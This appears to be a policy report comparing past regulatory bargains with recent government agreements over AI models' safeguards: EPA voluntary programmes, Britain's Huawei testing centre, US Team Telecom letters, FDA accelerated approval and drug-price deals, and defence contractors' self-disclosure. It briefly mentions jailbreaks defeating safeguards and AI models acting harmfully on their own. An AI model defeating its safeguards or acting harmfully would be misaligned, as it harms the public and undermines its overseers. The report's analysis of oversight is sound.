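Governments have used voluntary environmental programmes for decades. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency and industry associations developed 42 federal programmes from 1988, according to Mazurek's *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms*. Supporters saw them as a more practical and flexible way to regulate, while some environmental groups thought they obstructed stricter laws. Resources (2007) noted that the two camps sometimes drew opposite conclusions about the same programme, and that most research had examined why companies joined rather than what happened afterwards.

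*Reality Check*, a book of case studies edited by Morgenstern and Pizer, covers seven voluntary environmental programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan, including the EPA's 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals and the British Climate Change Agreements. According to the publisher's summary, most had positive results, but these were small compared with existing trends and with outside forces such as higher energy prices. Companies may also use up the cheapest improvements quickly. In *The effectiveness of voluntary environmental programs*, Morgenstern and Pizer conclude that deep cuts in pollution require mandatory programmes.

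Other evaluations were less favourable. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) reported that Darnall and Sides, two researchers at George Mason University, combined data on more than 30,000 firms and found that participants in voluntary programmes did worse than firms that stayed out. This doesn't prove that joining made companies dirtier, since firms with bad records may have had more reason to join. *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US* (Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, 2006) describes the underlying difficulty that companies weren't assigned to these programmes at random.

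Regulatory favours did not clearly solve the problem. The EPA told companies that joining 33/50 would not affect how it enforced the law against them. In a later programme, Performance Track, it offered participants less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits (Innes and Sam, 2008). Coglianese and Nash studied Performance Track and concluded in *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (The Regulatory Review, 2014) that agencies needed to recognise the "severe limits" of this kind of programme.

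These results are a better guide to AI pledges than to bargains like Anthropic's, because an American company could usually ignore a voluntary environmental programme without losing any sales. Project XL, which the EPA launched in 1995, came closer to a bargain over permission. The EPA offered to relax some environmental rules at a particular site if the company promised better environmental results overall. At a chip factory in Arizona, for example, Intel accepted limits on the whole site's air emissions and could then change its equipment without seeking a new approval each time. This was valuable because chipmakers constantly change their production methods.

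But Project XL was slower than supporters of bargaining would expect. Each site needed its own negotiation, often with state officials and local groups as well as the EPA. Congress never passed a law authorising the exchange, so companies worried they could be sued for breaking rules that the EPA had agreed to relax. The EPA stopped taking new proposals in the early 2000s.

The two sides also had trouble agreeing on what counted as better performance. Talks over a 3M factory in Minnesota collapsed in 1996 because the company and the EPA could not agree on how to guarantee that the site would pollute less than it would have under the ordinary rules. Officials who bargain over an AI model's safeguards don't yet have an agreed unit of measurement, as 3M and the EPA did with tons of emissions.

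## What happened when telecom companies promised security in return for market access?

Telecom regulators have tried similar bargains for much longer than AI regulators. From 2010, Britain let its network operators keep buying from Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, while a special centre searched the company's products for weaknesses. Its testers found hundreds of problems that Huawei was slow to repair. The United States let foreign-owned carriers operate in return for written promises about security, but officials rarely checked whether the carriers were keeping them.

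### Why Huawei paid for its own inspectors

In 2003 BT, Britain's largest telecom company, told officials that Huawei wanted to supply part of a £10 billion upgrade of its network. Officials worried that the Chinese state could use weaknesses in the equipment to intercept or disrupt traffic. The government could have intervened under a 1984 law, but it would have had to compensate BT, and officials judged the trade and diplomatic consequences too serious. They did not tell ministers about Huawei until 2006, a year after BT had signed the contract. These details come from *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by the Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentary body that oversees British intelligence.

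By 2010 Huawei was selling to other British operators too, and the government suggested an evaluation centre. No statute required one, but Huawei agreed in writing and opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, that November. Huawei kept its British customers and gained evidence of good faith to show more suspicious governments. British officials could now see the company's code and product plans.

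Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff. In January 2013 the centre had 22 staff, all British nationals with security clearance. The director, a former deputy director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, controlled hiring and the budget.

To do the work, the staff needed Huawei's source code, the version of a program that people can read. Huawei only began to release all the necessary code in March 2012, more than a year after the centre opened. Operators didn't have to use the centre, and only three of the five that bought Huawei equipment did.

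The committee had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre, and was alarmed to learn that Huawei did. It called this a "self-policing arrangement" and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff. If that proved impossible, the committee said, GCHQ should at least audit the centre's work and help choose its staff.

The government's national security adviser, Kim Darroch, reviewed the centre and decided to leave its staff on Huawei's payroll. According to the published summary of the review, the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of its suppliers, which would have complicated access for outsiders. Darroch also worried that taxpayers could be liable for commercial losses if GCHQ placed itself between Huawei and its customers. GCHQ would instead lead the appointment of senior staff, and a new board would oversee the centre.

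### The oversight board

The board began work in early 2014 under a senior GCHQ official, Ciaran Martin, with a Huawei executive as his deputy. Members were to decide by consensus, but GCHQ would make the final decision if they disagreed. By 2018 two more Huawei managers and the centre's director also sat on the board, alongside government officials and representatives of BT and Vodafone.

Each year the board hired Ernst & Young, at the government's expense, to check whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre. The auditors looked at areas such as budgets, hiring and the choice of products to test. They found only small faults, such as four requests for hardware that Huawei had taken more than 12 weeks to fill. The audit did not cover the quality of the testing, which government technical experts reviewed separately.

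In 2017 the board concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that any national security risks were "sufficiently mitigated", according to the UK Government's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017). But in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), the board said it could give "only limited assurance" of this.

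One reason was that the testers could not show they were examining the right software. Software companies convert source code into a binary, the machine-readable program that equipment runs. A tester who has read the source code can build a binary from it and compare the result with the one in use. If the two match, the tester has read the code that the network is running. Huawei's build process was so disorderly that the same source code did not reliably produce the same binary. By early 2018, Huawei and the centre had made one of the four products chosen for a trial build repeatably, but operators could not install that version.

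The other reason was old software from outside suppliers. Existing long-term support for some security-critical components would end in 2020, but Huawei planned to keep the products containing them in service for longer.

### Hundreds of problems and few repairs

The centre had 38 staff by the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year, up from 27 in 2017. It reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. In its *Annual Report 2019*, the board said Huawei had made "no material progress" on the problems the board had raised a year earlier.

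The testers compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station to see whether Huawei's work was improving. The older version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, from four releases. Each copy needs updating whenever someone finds a flaw in the library, so engineers could easily miss some. The newer version had only six complete copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

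Huawei had also told its programmers to replace certain risky memory-handling commands with safer ones. In places, programmers had given the risky command the safe one's name, so an inspector searching the code for the risky command could easily miss it. The board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

In September 2018 the board asked for a plan to repair just this one product. Huawei got a one-week extension, but the plan it submitted mostly described how its processes were meant to work. Given another four weeks, it made no substantive progress. Huawei also promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering worldwide, which the board described as a budget for "as yet unspecified activities".

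Some of these complaints were old. The government had first demanded better control of software versions in 2010. In 2016 the centre reported many of the same weaknesses, but Huawei rejected its findings. In 2019 the board concluded that the weaknesses existed across the company's products.

Huawei took the 2019 findings as proof that the arrangement worked. Its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* described the discovery of problems as a sign of "the HCSEC model working properly". That was a fair description of the testing, and the board had said almost the same. Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, went further and claimed that the board had confirmed there were no backdoors, or hidden ways into the equipment (Huawei (2019)), but it had not. The board reported that government experts did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects they had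 found. The testers could not rule out a backdoor because they could not match the code they read to the software in use.

### How the British bargain ended

In January 2020, despite two critical reports, the British government allowed Huawei to supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of 5G networks and banned it only from the most sensitive parts. In May the United States tightened its export controls on the chips Huawei used, so the company would have to redesign its products around components that British testers did not know. On 14 July ministers announced that operators must stop buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and remove any already installed by the end of 2027. They expected the change to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

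The July announcement was not legally binding on operators. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gave operators general security duties and let ministers restrict their use of equipment from companies the government designates as security risks. Ministers used that power in October 2022 to make the 2027 deadline binding on 35 operators. By then, 12 years after Huawei opened the centre, Britain had replaced the informal bargain with a statute.

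Testing had given the government a detailed account of Huawei's engineering, and officials cited the poor quality of that engineering when they limited the company's role in January 2020. Operators also learned which weaknesses to guard against in equipment they already owned. But the centre could not compel Huawei to fix anything. The government's cyber experts believed they could direct the repair of equipment already in Britain in an emergency, though they did not consider this sustainable. The timing suggests that without the American sanctions, Huawei might have kept its reduced role in British networks despite the reports.

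The centre's work continued after the ban because operators still had to run Huawei equipment safely for years. In September 2020 the board again reported limited assurance, while the experts reviewing the centre found that its abilities had improved, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

### Letters of assurance in the United States

A foreign-owned carrier that wants to offer international phone service in the United States needs authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) under section 214 of the Communications Act. For many years the FCC sent applications that raised security questions to a group of officials from the departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense, known as Team Telecom. No statute set up the group or gave it deadlines. If officials had concerns, they could ask the carrier to sign a letter of assurance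 or a longer security agreement, and then tell the FCC they did not object.

China Telecom's American subsidiary signed such a letter in 2007. It promised, among other things, to take all practicable measures to prevent unauthorised access to its American customers' records. The FCC made these promises a condition of the company's authorisation, so they had more legal force than Huawei's agreement with Britain, but enforcing them still depended on somebody noticing a breach.

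In June 2020 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that the government had done little to monitor whether carriers kept their security agreements. The Justice and Homeland Security departments had only a handful of employees to review new applications and monitor carriers that had already signed. In more than ten years they had made two site visits to China Telecom's American subsidiary. China Unicom, another state-owned carrier, had never signed a security agreement, so the departments had no terms to monitor. Reviews could also take years. China Mobile applied in 2011, and the FCC did not refuse it until 2019.

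President Trump had formalised the group two months before the Senate report, in an executive order of 4 April 2020. The order created a committee under the attorney general, gave it 120 days for an initial review and another 90 for harder cases, and let it re-examine existing authorisations. Five days after the order, the agencies recommended that the FCC revoke China Telecom's authorisation. They accused the company of making inaccurate statements to the government about where it stored American records, and to the public about its cybersecurity.

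The FCC revoked the authorisation in October 2021, 14 years after the letter. It found that China Telecom had broken some of its promises and that new promises would not help, because the government could not trust the company to keep them. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in December 2022. Earlier that year the FCC had also revoked China Unicom's authorisation on the agencies' recommendation, as the law firm Taft describes in *Team Telecom's Laser-Sharp Focus on China*.

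*Stranger Pings* (2026), an investigation by the House Select Committee on China, found that China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom still had equipment in the United States and connections to other networks there after revocation. The FCC could limit the services they sold, but it couldn't remove the equipment or the connections. None of the three companies cooperated until the committee issued subpoenas. The committee also found unusual internet routing around the time of notable Chinese hacks. The timing is a reason to investigate further, but it does not show that the carriers took part.

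### What AI regulators can learn

The British centre had 38 people studying one company and could describe that company's faults in detail, while Team Telecom had a few people for a whole industry and took more than a decade to act on a broken promise. AI bargains also create work that continues after a release. For example, Anthropic promised in June 2026 to report misuse and serious jailbreaks, so someone in government has to read those reports, ask about gaps and notice if they stop arriving. An office with enough staff to test new models may still have nobody free to do this, particularly if it already relies on companies' engineers and computing power.

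Testers also need to know that customers are getting the model they examined. Huawei's testers could at least try to check this by rebuilding its software and comparing the results. The developer of a closed AI model can change the model or its safeguards at any time. A government that reviews a model in August may know little about the version on sale in October unless the developer has to report changes and testers can check them.

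The two governments could withdraw permission only slowly. Britain gave operators more than seven years to remove Huawei's 5G equipment because faster removal would have disrupted phone service. By contrast, the Commerce Department's order took Anthropic's models offline within hours. That speed gives officials much stronger leverage over a closed model, though they may be tempted to use it before they have good evidence. Open-weight models are more like the carriers' leftover equipment, because a government can forbid further sales but can't retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

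Both telecom cases also lacked a practical penalty for ordinary failures. When Huawei submitted a useless repair plan, the board could ask for another or lower its assurance. Only ministers could exclude the company, and doing so would also hurt British operators. A smaller sanction, such as barring the sale of new products until Huawei had repaired the old ones, might have been easier to use. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a delay to its next model while the current one stayed on sale.

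The British board published much more about its work than the American government has about its AI reviews. All the board's members, including Huawei's, approved its 2018 and 2019 reports, which had no confidential annex. The board listed types of defect and counted unsafe commands without telling attackers how to carry out a particular break-in. AI testers could similarly publish how many serious jailbreaks they found and how many the developer had fixed, while keeping the prompts secret. In the United States, the public could read China Telecom's letter of assurance but got no regular reports on whether anyone was enforcing it, so the lack of site visits attracted little attention until the Senate investigated.

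### Where the comparison breaks down

Network equipment stays in place for years, so the British centre could aim to examine each relevant product at least once every two years. An AI developer may replace its best model several times in that period. A slow, thorough inspection would often finish when few people still used the model. AI testers have to work faster, and they may learn more by tracking a company's safeguards across models than by studying a single model in depth.

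In the telecom cases, British and American officials worried that China could order a supplier to spy or disrupt service, which is why they cared so much about security clearances and independence from headquarters. The American AI bargains mostly involve domestic companies, and officials worry instead that outsiders will misuse the models or that the models will act harmfully on their own. A developer usually wants to prevent these harms too, although it may resist a safeguard that annoys customers or delays a launch.

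This difference affects the British case less than one might expect, because the centre mainly found careless engineering. Huawei had strong commercial reasons to fix it, since the reports damaged its reputation in other countries, but made little progress. Its problems were spread through years of accumulated code. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's classifier in less than three weeks, but a developer can replace a classifier without altering the model. If testers objected to one of the model's own abilities, the fix could be much harder.

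## What happened when medicines were approved in return for later studies?

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let companies sell some medicines before proving that they help patients, provided the companies finish the proof afterwards. Published rules set the terms, so this is formal regulation rather than an informal bargain, but it is useful here because officials and researchers have counted how often companies meet obligations that fall due after approval. The US drug-price agreements of 2025 and 2026 are closer to the AI cases, since the government negotiated them company by company and kept most of the terms secret.

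### How accelerated approval works

A company normally has to show that its drug makes patients live longer or feel better, which can take years. The FDA created accelerated approval in response to patients' groups that wanted a more flexible standard for serious illnesses, according to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*. Under this pathway, the agency accepts a surrogate endpoint, an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For a cancer drug, this measure is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink.

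The company must then run a confirmatory trial, usually while the drug is on sale. If the trial shows a benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw its approval of the whole drug or of one indication (a disease the drug is approved to treat). The company can also withdraw the drug voluntarily.

Some patients have gained a lot from accelerated approval. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* notes that pembrolizumab, now an essential cancer treatment, reached people with advanced melanoma this way. Other patients have suffered side effects from drugs that turned out not to work.

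### Commitments and requirements

A postmarketing commitment is a study that a company agrees to carry out after approval although no law obliges it to, while a postmarketing requirement is one that the FDA can legally demand. Before 2007 the agency could demand studies in only a few situations, including accelerated approval and some research on children. For most other drugs it relied on commitments, and if a company never started the study, the FDA could do little except complain or try to take the drug off the market.

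A 2007 law, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, let the FDA require studies of serious safety risks for prescription drugs in general, even when the risk came to light after approval. It also introduced fines, which can reach $10 million for a company that keeps violating the requirements. That is a small sum for a company with a successful drug, but it gave the FDA a penalty stronger than a letter but weaker than a ban, which British officials never had with Huawei.

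Most of what Anthropic promised in June 2026 would count as commitments in this vocabulary. The Commerce Department's only stated penalty was to restrict the models again.

### How often the trials are late

The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) made the broadest count in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2022). It found that the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021 and that companies had not finished the confirmatory trials for 104 of them. Most of the 104 were still on schedule, but 35, or about one in eight of all the approvals, had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four of the 35 were between five and nearly twelve years late.

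Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials. Some of those drugs may have benefited patients, but nobody had yet confirmed it.

Companies aren't always to blame for a delay. BioPharma Dive lists changes in standard treatment and in drug ownership among the main causes. If doctors adopt a better treatment during a trial, the original comparison may no longer be useful or ethical. Selling a drug can also slow the trial, because patients who can get the drug from their doctor have little reason to join a study in which they might receive a placebo.

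Newer figures for cancer drugs look no better. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (2026) examined drugs approved on the basis of trials with no comparison group. Of 67 such drugs awaiting confirmation in the United States, 18 had missed their deadline. In China only 4 of 78 had, but China's scheme is newer, so fewer deadlines may have arrived. When approved uses based on such trials were withdrawn in the United States, withdrawal took five years on average and ten in the slowest case.

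A company can meet its duty to run a later study without showing that its drug helps patients live longer, because the FDA can accept other evidence, such as a longer period before the cancer grows. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (2025) followed 90 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020. Companies had satisfied the agency on 51, 16 had been withdrawn, and 23 were unresolved. Only 27 of the 90 had evidence that patients lived longer.

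*Factors in Time to Full Approval* studied 102 cancer indications that eventually won regular approval and found that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their trials soonest. Companies may hurry when they expect good results, but a small benefit also takes a larger and longer trial to detect. In either case, a missed deadline is a warning sign about the drug. Officials waiting for an AI company's promised safety data could reasonably treat a missed deadline the same way.

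### Makena

The FDA approved Makena in February 2011 to reduce the risk of premature birth in women who had already had one. A small study had found fewer early deliveries among women who took it, and the agency considered this reasonably likely to predict healthier babies.

The results of the confirmatory trial, which included about 1,700 women, came out in 2019. Women who received Makena gave birth early about as often as those who received a placebo, and their babies were no healthier. In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place two years later, according to The Hospitalist. Both sides could then submit written arguments until March 2023.

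On 6 April 2023 the FDA withdrew its approval of Makena and of eight applications for generic versions (FDA, 2023). The decision came two and a half years after the agency first proposed it (Craven, 2023) and about four years after the trial failed, and doctors could prescribe the drug the whole time.

Fortune (2023) reported that this was the first time the FDA had formally forced off the market a drug approved on promising early data. The FDA had overruled the maker of Avastin in 2011, but only on breast cancer, and the drug stayed on sale for other cancers. In earlier cases, companies had usually given in once the agency made its intentions clear, but a company willing to fight could keep selling for years.

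### What Congress changed in 2022

In December 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The agency must also set the trial's conditions, such as the number of patients and the completion date, by the day of approval. Companies must report progress about every six months, and a company that fails to pursue its trial diligently breaks the law. A quicker withdrawal procedure replaced the formal hearing that Makena's manufacturer had used.

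The power to require that a trial start early matters most, because a company that is slow to recruit patients now delays its own first sales. An early start doesn't guarantee that the company will finish on time, but a trial that has already enrolled patients is much harder to neglect than one that is only planned.

The FDA used the new withdrawal procedure for Pepaxto, a treatment for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. The agency had issued a safety alert in July 2021, months after approving the drug, according to an interview in AJMC (2025). The FDA took about seven months from its formal proposal to its final decision in February 2024, compared with 30 months for Makena. This comparison somewhat overstates the reform's effect, because the company had already stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States. According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, manufacturers will probably still have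 an adequate chance to propose solutions before they lose approval.

The FDA still made some questionable decisions under formal rules. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) criticised 3 of the 24 approvals it reviewed, all granted despite doubts among the agency's own reviewers or outside advisers. For one drug, records of some meetings with the company appeared to be missing. The inspectors could notice the gap because the FDA is supposed to keep a file on each decision. Nobody outside government knows whether a comparable file exists for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6.

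### Lower drug prices for tariff relief

On 31 July 2025 the Trump administration wrote to 17 large drug companies to demand "most-favored-nation" prices, which tie what Americans pay to prices in other rich countries. No statute required the companies to agree. Talks with Pfizer were deadlocked until 25 September, when President Trump announced new tariffs on imported drugs. He presented an agreement with Pfizer five days later, and officials told Bloomberg Government that the tariff announcement had been critical to it (*Pfizer's Drug-Price Deal With Trump Ended Months of Deadlock*, 2025).

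Pfizer promised to give every state's Medicaid programme, which insures poor and disabled people, access to the lower prices, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). In return, it was spared tariffs of up to 100% for three years (Fierce Healthcare, *Pfizer offers price concessions, $70B US outlay*). Companies in a later group of nine said they had also been exempted from future pricing mandates (Pharmaceutical Technology, *Trump administration ties pricing deals with another nine pharma companies*).

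All 17 companies had signed by late April 2026, and nine smaller ones followed on 31 August. The law firm Gibson Dunn reported in *MFN Goes Mid-Market* (2026) that, by the White House's count, the agreements then covered 89% of the branded drug market.

### Getting hold of the terms

The government published summaries of the agreements but not the contracts. By February 2026 it had not disclosed how it calculated the new prices, according to Axios' *Trump administration pressed on details of drug price deals* (2026). In October 2025 the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) asked two departments for the Pfizer agreement under the Freedom of Information Act, and it sued in January when they had not produced it. The departments then released substantially redacted documents, and Public Citizen is still in court over the rest. Senate Democrats introduced a bill to force disclosure.

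Company filings with the securities regulator revealed that at least some of the agreements expire after three years, and Merck and Sanofi disclosed that theirs exclude certain expensive or newly launched drugs, according to Patients For Affordable Drugs Now's *The Week in Review in Prescription Drug Pricing* (2026). The terms of AI agreements could become public in the same way if Anthropic goes public, because it would have to tell investors about serious risks to its business.

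The redacted Pfizer and Lilly contracts became news in September 2026. In the Pfizer contract, the health department promised to take "all regulatory, administrative, and other actions necessary" to carry out the agreement, according to *Trump's drug 'mirage' exposed as watchdog cries foul* (Culliton, 2026), which recounts the Washington Post's reporting. Both companies had promoted their agreements before settling the final terms. A White House spokesman said that publishing the contracts would expose commercially sensitive information and undermine talks with other companies. The concern about other talks is sensible while officials are still negotiating, but it gets weaker as more companies sign.

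### Did prices fall?

Public evidence does not come close to establishing Trump's claim in September 2026 that the United States now had the lowest drug prices in the world. A year earlier, he had said that Pfizer would offer Medicaid all its prescription medicines at lower prices. NPR asked Pfizer and 16 other companies about the discounts for *A year ago, President Trump pledged to lower Medicaid drug prices* (2026). None would confirm that the discounts covered all their drugs, and two said the terms were confidential.

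Thomas Hwang, a doctor at Brigham and Women's Hospital, told NPR that companies have a strong incentive to pick drugs on which Medicaid already gets its best discounts. In an invented example, a drug's list price is 100, Medicaid pays 40 after confidential rebates, and the foreign price is 38. If the company matches the foreign price, it can advertise a cut of 62 although Medicaid saves only 2. Outsiders can't tell because they don't know what Medicaid was paying before.

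The White House published a paper on the policy's savings in May 2026. Three days later, the health research group KFF cautioned in *A Look at the GENEROUS Model* (2026), named after the Medicaid pilot programme for the discounts, that savings would depend on details still confidential or uncertain. States also had to opt in, and the government postponed the deadlines. On 18 September, the day after NPR's report, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced lower prices for all 50 states' programmes. This addresses the doubts about how many states would join, but not Hwang's concern about which drugs the companies would include.

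The government may also have given up a stronger policy by making the agreements. Medicare officials had proposed two mandatory pricing programmes, which they expected to save $27 billion in total, according to Patients For Affordable Drugs Now (2026). Bilodeau (2026), in *A hidden tradeoff in Trump’s MFN drug deals*, reports one researcher's estimate that the agreements could reduce projected Medicare savings by nearly 80%. This estimate suggests that a government can lose the benefits of future rules when it exempts a company from them in return for concessions. For example, an AI company's promise to share test results could leave the public worse off if the company was exempted from a testing law in return.

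Critics have weaker evidence that the companies profited from the agreements. The Democratic minority on the Senate health committee (HELP) noted that the companies that signed earned $177 billion in 2025, up from $107 billion in 2024. But the first agreement came on September 30, 2025, so the agreements can explain little of that increase.

### Why leverage falls after approval

A drug company waiting for approval loses sales every month, so it has a strong reason to do whatever the FDA asks. Once the drug is on sale, the company can profit by delaying the confirmatory trial, which tests whether the drug really works. Suppose a drug earns $10 million a month and its maker privately expects a 60% chance that the trial will fail and end those sales. Before approval, a month's delay costs the company $10 million. After approval, each month's delay in finishing the trial earns it $6 million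 on average, so a $10 million fine would cancel the gain from less than two months of delay.

Anthropic had fully delivered only one of its promises when Fable 5 returned. Officials following the logic of the 2022 drug reform would have asked it to set up the reporting channel and hand over the promised computing power before the model came back. Customers would have waited longer, so this approach suits a launch planned months ahead better than a sudden shutdown.

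A government can also keep some leverage by setting an end date for what it grants. The drug companies' tariff relief lasts three years, after which officials can negotiate again without proving that anyone broke a promise. But the companies' price commitments may end at the same time.

Governments probably lose less leverage over an AI company after a model's release than over a drug company after a drug's approval. A drug company may depend on one product for a decade, but an AI developer soon wants a smooth launch for its next model. Officials can raise a broken promise at that point, if they have kept track of it.

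### Where AI differs from medicine

The FDA and a company can agree before a trial begins on what would count as success. Makena's manufacturer could dispute what should follow from the failed trial, but anyone could see the rate of early births. AI safety tests mostly lack such agreed measures of success, as the dispute over Fable 5's flaw showed, and any AI regulator modelled on drug approval would have to create them.

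Test results also go out of date faster in AI than in medicine. A drug that prevents early births in a well-run trial will probably still do so next year, but a new jailbreak can defeat a safeguard that passed all its tests.

The risks also fall on different people. Patients who take an unproven drug accept most of the danger themselves, usually because they are seriously ill and have few alternatives. If someone uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network, the patients harmed may never have used the model or had any say in its release.

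## What happened when defence suppliers and encryption firms were trusted to cooperate?

From 1986 the Pentagon invited defence contractors to report their own fraud in the hope of leniency. It also let them vouch for their own cybersecurity. Officials replaced voluntary fraud reporting with a legal duty in 2008, and were still trying to replace the cybersecurity arrangement in 2026. A third bargain, over encryption, looks most like the AI cases because the government offered to relax an export control. It had collapsed by 2000, partly because the feature officials wanted would have made the products less secure.

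### Reporting your own fraud

President Reagan appointed a commission in 1985 to address allegations of widespread fraud and mismanagement in defence buying, according to *Who We Are* by the Defense Industry Initiative on Business Ethics and Conduct (DII). Contractors founded DII in response to the commission's report of February 1986. They promised to monitor their own compliance with procurement law and to report violations.

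The Pentagon opened its Voluntary Disclosure Program that July to receive the reports. A contractor had to report a problem before learning that investigators were about to find it, correct the problem, and cooperate. In return, the government generally let the company investigate itself first and then checked the results. The company could expect to pay less than the triple damages the law allows for false claims, and officials would put off any decision to suspend it from new contracts. The Justice Department could still prosecute it.

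Congress's auditors reviewed the results in GAO's *DOD Procurement* (1996). By September 1994, 138 contractors had made 325 disclosures, while more than 32,000 companies did business with the Pentagon. Nearly half of the 100 largest contractors had taken part, but few of the others had. Annual disclosures peaked at 58 in fiscal 1988 and fell to 25 in 1994.

GAO found no data to explain the decline, though the programme had obvious drawbacks for a company considering disclosure. Cases took an average of 2.8 years to close, and 29 of the 44 cases from the 1990 fiscal year were still open four years later. Investigators were supposed to send a progress report every 90 days and then meet other officials to review the case. They sent the reports inconsistently, and the meetings weren't taking place because staff were scarce and new cases took priority. The Pentagon and the Justice Department also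 disagreed about whether some disclosures were voluntary, so one department could accept a contractor's disclosure while the other suspected that the company had come forward only because it was about to be caught.

In 1986 Congress increased the share of recovered money that a whistleblowing employee could receive for suing a contractor on the government's behalf. These suits rose steadily as voluntary disclosures fell. Only 4 of the 129 closed disclosure cases overlapped with a whistleblower's suit, but in one of them the whistleblower revealed further fraud and greatly increased what the government recovered.

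### From invitation to duty

*The Department of Justice's Call for Integrity* (Styles, 2008) reports that the programme received five disclosures in 2006 and two in 2007. Styles, a former head of federal procurement policy, cautioned that many contractors reported problems informally to an inspector general or to the official in charge of their contract. Industry groups said the numbers were low because better internal controls had left less fraud to report. The Justice Department was unconvinced because it kept prosecuting violations that no contractor had disclosed.

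The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, had already tried compulsion. Its voluntary scheme rarely produced a report, so in 2004 it began to write a duty to disclose into its contracts. The office believed that the change improved its relations with contractors, according to *The Federal Acquisition Regulation Mandatory Disclosure Rule Program* (Miller, 2012). This is plausible because a manager who volunteers damaging information may have to explain to shareholders why the company invited a lawsuit, and under the new contracts the manager can answer that disclosure was required.

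In May 2007 the Justice Department asked for a similar duty to disclose across the government. Of the 36 respondents who commented on that part of the first draft, 17 opposed it and wanted disclosure to stay voluntary. The Department of Defense, GSA and NASA replied in *Federal Acquisition Regulation; FAR Case 2007-006, Contractor Business Ethics Compliance Program* (2008) that contractors had "largely ignored" the voluntary policy for ten years. Styles feared that under a rule, companies would look for ways to justify their conduct by its wording instead of doing what was best for the customer.

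The first draft of the disclosure rule exempted contracts performed abroad and purchases of commercial products. The overseas exemption caused a public outcry, and in June 2008 Congress passed a law that required disclosure in both cases. The final rule took effect on 12 December 2008. A contractor with credible evidence of certain crimes or false claims must report it promptly, and the government can bar a company from new contracts if a senior manager knowingly fails to report it.

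Reports to the Pentagon's inspector general then rose sharply. The first six-month figure below comes from the watchdog group POGO (2011), and the later two come from *Mandatory Disclosures for Federal Government Contractors* (Sacilotto and Muhlendorf, 2018).

| Period | Rule | Disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 1988 (the peak) | Voluntary | 58 |
| Fiscal year 1994 | Voluntary | 25 |
| 2006 | Voluntary | 5 |
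| 2007 | Voluntary | 2 |
| October 2009 to March 2010 | Mandatory | 73 |
| October 2016 to March 2017 | Mandatory | 274 |
| October 2017 to March 2018 | Mandatory | 113 |

The money returned did not rise in proportion. Contractors returned more than $200 million in the first decade of mandatory disclosure, according to Capaccio's *Defense Contractors Return $200 Million in Self-Reporting Waste*. The Pentagon had credited the voluntary programme with $290 million in about eight years, but GAO rejected $75 million of that because the government had later paid it back to the contractor. The two totals may not cover the same things, but they suggest that mandatory disclosure mostly brought in small cases. In the six months to March 2018, 68% of disclosures concerned labour charges, such as employees billing for hours they had not worked.

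Mandatory disclosures still led to very few criminal cases, according to Sacilotto and Muhlendorf, two lawyers who advise contractors. They said prosecutors usually learned of the cases they pursued from an inspector general or a whistleblower. The government published little about what it did with the reports, as POGO complained, so outsiders had trouble judging the rule.

Anthropic's promise to report misuse raises the same problem of volume, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick described a much broader duty than Anthropic did. The contractors' experience supports Anthropic's narrower version, since requiring companies to report every incident, however minor, can overwhelm an understaffed office. But it also suggests that officials shouldn't rely on the company alone to decide what is significant.

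### Vouching for your own cybersecurity

Defence contractors often keep sensitive but unclassified government information on their own networks. The Pentagon's contracts required them to follow a published NIST standard for protecting it. By signing, a company promised to meet the standard, and officials generally accepted the promise without checking.

In 2019, at the request of the secretary of defence, the Pentagon's auditors checked how well contractors protected sensitive unclassified information on their own networks. They selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen had an expired contract or kept no such information on their own networks, so the auditors examined the other nine. DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) lists problems including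 weak passwords, known vulnerabilities that nobody had fixed, and logins that didn't require a second proof of identity. The nine companies weren't chosen as a statistical sample, so the audit can't show how common such faults were across the industry.

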